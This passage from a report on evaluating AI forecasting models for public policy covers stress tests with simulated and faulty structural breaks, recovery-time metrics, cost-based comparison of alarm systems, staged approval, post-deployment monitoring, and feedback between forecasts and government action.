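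The break did affect the methods' uncertainty estimates differently. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the jump inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes.

The team then varied the jump from 3 to 15 times the noise. They report that TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA grew with the size of the jump, but the estimated effect is small and its 95% interval includes zero.

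The ranking changed for longer forecasts. Over steps 25 to 48, ARIMA had the better worst ratio (1.41 compared with 1.80), excluding one process that simulates growth levelling off. On long histories of that process, the series stayed near 200 while TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, a decline that a 12-step test would have missed.

The worst case here is also an average over 200 series, so it doesn't limit how bad a single forecast can be. A test for policy use should therefore report the largest individual errors too.

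### When a severe shift does no harm

Designers of stress tests tend to assume that a larger shift makes a harder test. Bishi and colleagues examined this assumption with two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on three real traffic datasets. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and one group of road sensors with another. They measured the size of each shift mainly by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between two sets of readings when both are sorted from lowest to highest.

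| Shift in San Diego traffic | Severity (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM 2.5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55 | +29% | +8% |
| One group of sensors to another | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142 | −34% | −35% |

The mildest shift did the most harm. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between severity and harm was −0.47, though with so few shifts this could be due to chance. The correlation was negative partly because off-peak traffic is easier to predict. When the team measured harm as the loss of skill relative to a historical average, the correlation was 0.02.

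The explanation lies in how these models prepare their inputs. They subtract the history's mean $m$, divide by its standard deviation $s$, make a forecast on that standard scale, and then convert it back:

$$f(x) = s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+m .$$

If every value in the history rises by $b$, then $m$ rises by $b$ and $s$ stays the same. The network $g$ therefore receives the same input, and the final forecast rises by $b$. For example, if the model forecasts 16 and the outcome is 17, adding 1,000 to the whole series changes the forecast to 1,016 and the outcome to 1,017, so the error is still 1. The measured severity of this shift is 1,000, and it could be arbitrarily large without increasing the error.

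The proof covers only a shift that affects the entire history and the future equally. Just after a break, the history contains both levels. If the level jumped by 20 halfway through and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the whole history is about 10. Standardising then shrinks ordinary fluctuations to about a fifth of their usual size, and the model may handle them differently. A simulated test should therefore vary both the size of the break and how much of the history comes after it.

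When Bishi and colleagues trained a specialised traffic model on weekdays only, its average weekend error was 29.3 vehicles. A training set of the same size that included weekends reduced the error to 15.4. This shows how much exposure to a regime matters, although weekends aren't structural breaks because they come on a known schedule.

### When the break in the data is false

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on histories they had deliberately corrupted. They used six datasets on energy, electricity demand and weather, with four kinds of fault at five levels of severity. For each of the 120 combinations, every model forecast the next 96 steps from 20 clean histories and from corrupted versions of them. They placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most.

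The figures below are median increases in squared error. LSTM and GRU are older neural networks that process a series one step at a time.

| Model | Brief spike, recorded at the wrong time | Broken links between series | Apparent change of regime, with missing data | Sensor fault that spreads to other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| GRU | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| Repeat the last value | 0% | 0% | 27,000% | 2,100% |
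| Moirai | 2% | 0% | 46,000% | 4,900% |
| Chronos | 3% | 0% | 69,000% | 5,800% |
| TimesFM | 8% | 1% | 87,000% | 10,000% |

(An 87,000% increase in squared error means that the typical error grew about thirtyfold.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are accurate but fragile. This is right for faulty data but shouldn't be applied to structural breaks, because the researchers altered only the history and scored every forecast against the original future. Suppose a meter that normally reads 100 starts reading 150. In this test the true value is still 100, so a forecaster that follows the readings is wrong by 50 and one that ignores them is right. If demand had really risen to 150, the result would be reversed.

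The normalisation that makes a real level shift harmless therefore causes large errors when the shift is false. The LSTM's small loss suggests that its forecasts hardly respond to the recent level, which could be a serious weakness after a real break. No forecaster that receives only the readings can be right in both cases, because the histories are the same. A fair test would include real and false breaks in known proportions, and outside information, such as a maintenance record, that helps tell them apart.

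In the study, models that were more accurate on clean data suffered larger percentage increases in error under faults, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and robustness. This is partly arithmetic, because dividing by a small clean error gives a large percentage. When the team ranked models by their actual errors on the two most damaging kinds of fault, the correlation with clean accuracy was close to zero (0.03 and 0.06). Accuracy on clean data was therefore almost no help in predicting accuracy under those faults, which is still a strong reason to test for them separately.

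### Time-to-recovery

An average error after a break mixes the size of the initial miss with the speed of adaptation. Time-to-recovery, the measure that *Position* proposes, isolates the speed by counting the observations until the error returns to its earlier level:

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_b+k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\} ,$$

where $t_b$ is the time of the break, $E$ is the error at a given time, and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the forecaster's average error in a stable period before the break.

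Suppose two forecasters each have an average error of 2 before the level jumps from 100 to 120. The first confidently forecast no change, so it misses by 20, then halves its error with each observation. The second hedged its forecast, so it misses by only 12, but it then reduces its error by a quarter with each observation.

| Observations after the break | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
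| Confident forecaster's error | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hedged forecaster's error | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The confident forecaster has a time-to-recovery of 4, compared with 7 for the hedged one, despite a larger first error. The hedged forecaster has the smaller total error for the first five columns, and the totals are almost equal after the sixth. The hedged forecaster suits someone who must act immediately after a break, and the confident one suits someone who can wait a few months.

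The definition needs correcting before it is used on noisy data. With a typical noise of 2, a forecast that is still off by 5 has about an 11% chance of landing within 2 of the next observation, which the formula would count as a recovery. Averaging the errors over many simulated series with the same break solves this.

A break can also make the series permanently noisier, so that even a perfect forecaster's error never returns to its old level. The evaluator can then use the forecaster's error on a series that followed the new process from the start as the baseline. The evaluator should also report the errors themselves alongside the recovery time, because a poor forecaster has a high baseline error that is easy to return to.

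### Do the results transfer to real breaks?

The main objection to testing on simulated breaks is that they contain only what their designers imagined. A simulated jump in the level leaves the noise, the seasonal pattern and the links between series unchanged, but a real crisis may change all of them. Governments also respond to real crises, often in ways that alter the outcome.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tests forecasts for four regions, made between July 2020 and January 2021 during a real break. One model assumed that the whole shift had happened at once. The actual change was gradual, so the model's intervals were too narrow during the adjustment. Testing the model on simulated breaks built on the same assumption would not have revealed this problem.

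Simulated breaks may also resemble ones in a model's training data. *TempoPFN* (2025) describes a forecasting model trained entirely on artificial series, some of which switch between regimes with different averages and volatility. TimesFM-3's training data include artificial series too. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that generating a series from new random numbers ensures that a model hasn't memorised it, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of process. They found that TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was 4 to 6% larger on processes that no classical method fits, including the one with a break. Training on similar processes could explain that, but so could ARIMA's poor fit.

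There is only weak direct evidence that results on simulated series carry over to real ones. For each of 1,000 real monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues used the most similar simulated series to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the results and were no better than making the same prediction for every series. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3 did not differ significantly from the classical methods. A few series worsened its average because it extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. The simulated jumps would not have revealed this problem because they settle immediately at a new level.

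Basing simulated breaks on real data may help a little. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) strengthened existing features of real series, such as a trend or a change of regime, and used the results to recommend three models for other real series with the same feature. The top three models on an ordinary leaderboard included the best model in 65.4% of cases. Choosing three by accuracy on the altered series raised this to 66.4%, and choosing them by how closely their forecasts followed the alteration raised it to 68.7%. For changes of regime, both methods included the best model in 25 of 37 cases, compared with 24 for the leaderboard.

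The most encouraging case comes from Merrill and colleagues, who found the same fault in simulated epidemics and in real COVID-19 data. Their result shows that a particular fault can carry over from simulations to real data, but it doesn't establish how often that fault will matter.

This evidence supports using simulations more for finding faults than for ranking forecasters. If a model can't follow a large, clean jump after 50 observations, there is little reason to trust it in a messier crisis, but passing that test is only a minimum. Several people who didn't build the forecasters could design breaks independently, so that the test depends less on one person's imagination. Zhao and colleagues also suggest publishing the types of fault but keeping some combinations secret, so that developers can't tune their models to the test. An evaluator could then use the simulation results to register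 a prediction of which forecaster will recover fastest, and check it after the next real break.

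## Deciding whether a forecaster can advise policy

Several public bodies already use machine forecasters, usually alongside older methods. Some tested them on decades of past data and others on much less, but their published results contain little evidence about structural breaks.

### What public bodies have required so far

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture sent 38 million farmers weekly AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start. Crops may fail if a farmer plants after an early burst of rain and a long dry spell follows. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers chose the models. They started test forecasts on fixed dates from May onwards, rather than shortly before the known start of the rains, so that false alarms would count. Most AI weather models train on data from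 1979 onwards, so the team also tested the models on 1965 to 1978. It rejected GraphCast for poor skill at long lead times, and FuXi because it predicted no start to the rains in some years. It also ruled out FuXi-S2S, which it couldn't run on current data, and GenCast, which was too slow to test over many years.

The ministry's forecast also had to beat what farmers already knew, a condition set out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon by that date can rule out the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42%. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat this updated baseline, but a blend of two AI models and the baseline did, so the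 ministry sent out the blend.

That year the monsoon arrived eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, and its Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical record. The blend succeeded in unusual weather, and the team had archived the forecasts when it made them. But this was a single season, and unusual weather isn't a structural break.

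The US National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in its operations in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the center tested the models with partners before using them for operational decisions, and he warns against judging a model by one storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the model led on track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

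The official forecasts were better than the models at detecting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season. It also includes only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it doesn't count false alarms.

The European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's forecasts of core inflation in 2025 with the bank's official projections. In two of the four quarters, the model's central range was mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation exceeded the projection by 0.2 percentage points. These warnings were useful, but the surprises were small and four quarters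 is a very short test. The model also updated its forecasts several times a quarter, so some used newer data than the projections.

The bank adopted the model when the inflation surge was well under way. Its method, a quantile regression forest, builds forecasts from past outcomes, and in its standard form it can't predict inflation higher than any in its training data, which is a serious limitation in a structural break. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes a more experimental approach, which asks two language models, OpenAI o1 and Grok 2, for medium-term inflation forecasts.

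Aid agencies use forecasts to release money before a disaster. The United Nations' early pilots covered only climate events and disease outbreaks, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action*. Howson argues in *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations* that fixed triggers suit conflict less well because nobody can predict it with the same certainty as the weather. The Danish Refugee Council still uses forecasts of displacement to trigger aid in seven countries, in a programme that runs until the end of 2027, according to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* reports that the council combines the model's forecasts with warnings from local communities and doesn't rely on one automated threshold.

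### Turning scores into costs

Whether any of these forecasters is good enough depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a crisis occurs in 5% of months. Preparing for a month costs 1, an unprepared crisis costs 10, and preparation averts the whole loss. System A raises an alarm before 60% of crises and in 10% of calm months. System B raises one before 20% of crises and in 1% of calm months. (They are unrelated to the forecasters A and B in the earlier example.)

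If $\pi$ is the share of months with a crisis, $H$ the share of crises caught, $F$ the share of calm months with a false alarm, and $L$ the loss from an unprepared crisis, the average monthly cost is

$$\text{Cost} = \pi H + (1-\pi)F + \pi(1-H)L .$$

| | Preparing for real crises | False alarms | Missed crises | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 88.5% |
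| System B | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 95% |
| Never prepare | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Always prepare | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |

B is right more often, but relying on it costs 29% more. Never raising an alarm would be almost exactly as accurate as B.

The choice depends on the loss and the crisis rate. The crisis rate is fixed at 5% in the middle column below, and the loss is fixed at 10 in the last column.

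| Cheapest option | Loss from an unprepared crisis | Share of months with a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | Below 2 | Below 0.6% |
| System B | 2 to 5.3 | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| System A | 5.3 to 44 | 2.4% to 20% |
| Always prepare | Above 44 | Above 20% |

Nobody knows the crisis rate exactly, but the cost formula is linear in $\pi$, so only the average of the plausible rates matters. If 1% and 9% are equally likely, the expected costs are the same as at 5%, and A is still the better choice. Choosing A when the true rate is 1% adds 0.05 a month to the expected cost, which is less than the 0.24 added by choosing B when the rate is 9%.

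A short history can easily give the wrong rate. If the true rate is 5%, five years have a 19% chance of containing at most one crisis. An evaluator who relied on that history alone would estimate a rate below 2% and choose B.

The share of crises that A catches is even harder to establish. A costs less than B only if it catches at least 39% of them. If it caught six out of ten in a backtest, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from 26% to 88%, so ten crises are too few to decide between the two systems. A break may also change both systems' rates.

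A's advantage also depends on how much preparing helps. If preparing averts only half the loss, the total loss is 0.475 with A and 0.47 with B, so A is no longer better. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of how well preparation works, which no forecasting score can provide.

A forecaster that gives probabilities lets each user choose their own alarm level. With these costs, a user should prepare whenever the chance of a crisis exceeds 10%. Someone who would lose 50 should prepare at 2%. Aitken and colleagues also recommend probabilities because a 30% risk that the rains are a false start may be too high for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop, but acceptable to one with another income. A and B could even be the same forecaster with alarms set at different probabilities.

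### A test in four stages

The stages below run from the quickest to the slowest. Their pass conditions apply to the example above, and the evaluator should set them before seeing any results.

| Stage | Pass condition | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of existing results | The developer supplies every dated forecast and the number of versions tried, and the forecaster at least matches the users' present method on ordinary questions | How much calm lies behind a good average | Performance in a break, if the earlier tests contained none |
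| Leak-checked backtest | The forecaster catches at least four of ten registered crises, and costs less than the present method over those crises and similar false alarms, even after an allowance for leakage | Whether it largely ignores real warnings | Its exact hit rate, or whether it is completely free of leaks |
| Simulated breaks | Its error returns to normal in the time users can afford to wait, with no impossible forecasts along the way | Slow recovery and other specific faults | How often those faults will matter in the world |
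| Live trial | Forecasts arrive on time, with at most five false alarms in 24 calm months | Practical failures, and false alarms that the backtest missed | Performance in a crisis, unless one occurs |

These conditions will sometimes pass a bad forecaster or fail a good one. If the ten crises are independent, a forecaster that catches 60% of crises on average has about a 95% chance of catching at least four, while one that catches 20% has a 12% chance. System A would meet the live trial's limit on false alarms 97% of the time. A system that raises false alarms in 30% of calm months would meet it 23% of the time, although using that system would cost more than never preparing, even if it caught as many crises as A.

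In the live trial, the forecaster runs as it would in service, but nobody acts on its forecasts. The evaluator stores a dated copy of each forecast where the developer can't change it. For disease forecasting, a live contest like the one Google's system won in 2025/26 can provide much of the evidence that a live trial would.

A live trial can expose practical problems that are easy to miss in a backtest. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that the main US physics model finishes its run about an hour after the hurricane center must publish its forecast, so forecasters have to use an adjusted version of the previous run. One of the AI models in India's blend needs sea temperatures that weren't available in real time, so Masiwal and colleagues substituted historical averages.

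India's programme had no separate stage of this kind and ran into some of these problems in service. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the forecasters' own definition, before any forecast went out. A trial the year before might have caught this.

The live trial provides limited evidence because crises are rare. If a crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each month, a two-year trial has a 29% chance of containing none, and collecting ten would take about 17 years on average. Running the trial in many countries at once captures more local crises but adds little evidence about global ones. A forecaster can therefore pass all four stages without showing that it will work in the next break. It makes sense to approve it first for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as moving supplies, and to require more evidence before it influences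 a lockdown or an interest-rate decision.

The agency should also check whether the forecasts change anyone's decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that, for people managing risk, such changes are a better measure of a forecast's value than one season's harvest or profit. A farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield, and then harvest less in a wet year. Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecasts correctly. A confident but wrong forecast also changes decisions, so this check can't replace tests of calibration.

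### Watching for a break after approval

Once a forecaster is in use, the simplest sign of a break is a run of outcomes outside its intervals. An 80% interval should miss one outcome in five. If the forecasts are independent, four or more misses in five would happen by chance only about 0.7% of the time. But forecasts for overlapping periods can miss together. Even when the forecasts are independent, checking 24 separate groups of five has a 15% chance of turning up at least one such run.

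Outcomes can take months to arrive, so it's sensible to monitor the inputs too. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the asset manager BlackRock measures how much today's markets differ from past periods across 300 variables. Such measurements can reveal unfamiliar conditions before any forecast has failed, but they can't prove that the forecaster will fail, since shifts that looked severe in the traffic data often did no harm. They can also miss a break in which the inputs stay within their usual ranges but affect the outcome differently.

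Some breaks are public knowledge from the first day. If a government announces a lockdown, for example, someone should have the authority to declare, without waiting for a statistical alarm, that the forecaster is operating outside its tested conditions.

Changing a forecaster also weakens the evidence from its earlier tests. When ECMWF upgraded the ensemble version of its AI weather model in 2026, it published a list of known issues and results for January to March that used starting conditions from two versions of its physics-based system. An agency that buys forecasts from a company should ask for comparable results and a list of known issues with each upgrade, and repeat the backtest whenever the underlying language model changes.

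When there are signs of a break, the agency can widen the forecast by mixing it with a cautious fallback. If $f$ is the forecaster's probability, $g$ the fallback's, and $\lambda$ the chance that a break has begun, then

$$p = (1-\lambda)f + \lambda g .$$

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a crisis at 3%, but crises followed 25% of similar disruptions in the past. If the chance that a break has begun, $\lambda$, is 40%, the combined forecast is 11.8%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the agency should prepare despite the forecaster's 3% estimate. The estimate of $\lambda$ will be rough, but ignoring the possibility of a break means setting $\lambda$ to zero.

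Withholding a forecast is better when the forecaster has done worse than the fallback since the disruption began, or when essential inputs are missing. India's team withheld forecasts from the outset in regions where dry spells often follow the first rains, and where the date the rains start varies a lot within one forecast area. Withholding also has a drawback, because users then rely on something else, and the agency should know how well that performs.

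Users should write these rules down before they see a forecast they dislike. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which its author's own movement was working towards. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. The author decided that the question was probably outside the range of things they were good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". The author may well have been right, but a user who decides this after seeing the answer can dismiss any unwelcome forecast.

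### Comparing people and machines in the same crisis

After a crisis, the agency will want to know whether its human experts would have done better than the AI forecaster. A fair comparison requires both to answer the same questions at the same times with the same information. The hurricane center compares models only at forecast times when all of them are available. When it issues an unscheduled update because a storm has changed unexpectedly, it still scores the original forecast, so its forecasters get no credit for the later correction.

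Comparing experts with an AI model gets harder once the experts start using it. Hurricane forecasters consulted AI models during the 2025 season, so the official forecasts reflected some of the models' skill. To measure the experts' separate contribution, the agency could ask a few of them to record a forecast before seeing the model's and a revised one afterwards. If the revisions usually make good forecasts worse during breaks, consulting the model does harm even if its own forecasts score well.

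Institutions' statements about their experts need checking in the same way. Hogsett says the official hurricane forecast is more skilful than any individual model. In 2025 it beat most models, but it did not beat DeepMind's on short-range Atlantic tracks. The official forecasts may still be more useful for planning, because from 2023 to 2025 they changed less between updates than those of several leading models.

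### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

If a government acts on a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the unsolved problems in forecasting with language models.

Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of failing if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it intervenes, and the government intervenes whenever the forecast is 20% or higher. A forecast of 40% triggers a rescue, which reduces the risk to 10%. A forecast of 10% triggers nothing, so the risk stays at 40%. No forecast can match the risk that results from it. The forecaster gets its best expected Brier score, 0.10, by forecasting exactly 20%, whereas the useful warning of 40% has an expected score of 0.18. The Brier score is not proper here because the forecast affects the event.

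The problem doesn't arise when preparation reduces the damage but doesn't change the event. Planting later doesn't change when the monsoon arrives, and evacuating a town doesn't change a hurricane's path. Evaluators can therefore score forecasts of rainfall or storm tracks as usual, but not forecasts of crop losses or deaths, which preparation can change.

Where action can prevent the event, the forecaster should give two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't. The evaluator can then score the one that matches what the government did. This only partly solves the problem, because governments tend to act when the danger is greatest. Crises might therefore be more common after interventions than without them, even if every intervention helps. Astral Codex Ten points out that prediction markets have the same difficulty with conditional questions, and suggests asking an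 AI about the effect of the action. That may produce useful advice, but there is no reliable way to score it.

Choosing at random whether to act can separate the effect of the action from the reasons for taking it. In the cost example, preparing and not preparing are equally good when the risk is exactly 10%. For forecasts between 10% and 12%, the agency could decide by lottery at an expected cost of at most 0.2 for each case left unprepared. Over many cases, it could compare the outcomes with and without preparation. This might be acceptable for moving supplies early, but few governments would agree to decide on a bank rescue or an evacuation at random.

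In a live trial, forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict unless they stay private until those outcomes are known. The conflict forecasting system VIEWS, which PRIO runs with Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. Anyone can check these dated forecasts against what happened, but governments and aid agencies can also act on them, which may change the outcome.

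### When the human alternative also fails

An imperfect forecaster may be worth using if the present method is worse. Economists have mostly failed to predict recessions a year ahead, and *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) describes the accuracy of aid agencies' usual scenario-building exercises as limited. Suppose an agency's experts catch 30% of crises and raise false alarms in 5% of calm months. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, relying on them costs 0.41 a month. System A costs 0.325, even though it misses four crises in ten, and it remains cheaper unless its hit rate falls below about 41%.

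The agency can use both the experts and A. If their alarms are independent, preparing when either raises one would catch 72% of crises, with false alarms in 14.5% of calm months, at a cost of 0.31. Preparing only when both raise one would catch just 18%, at a cost of 0.42. In practice, their alarms will coincide more often than independent ones would, because both respond to the same news, so the gain from combining them will be smaller.

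AI forecasters are also faster and cheaper than human ones. An AI forecast described on Astral Codex Ten took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters may need weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. After a structural break, an agency could rerun the AI forecaster every day as news arrives. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that India's programme spent less than half a cent per farmer on sending out its forecasts.

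The best argument against relying on an AI forecaster is that many agencies may share its failures. If agencies in seven countries use the same model, one fault can mislead all of them in the same month, while separate teams of experts will make at least partly different mistakes. An agency that lets its experts go will also have nobody to take over when it has to withhold the model's forecast. The decision to keep them should also account for their cost and the chance that they would miss the same break.
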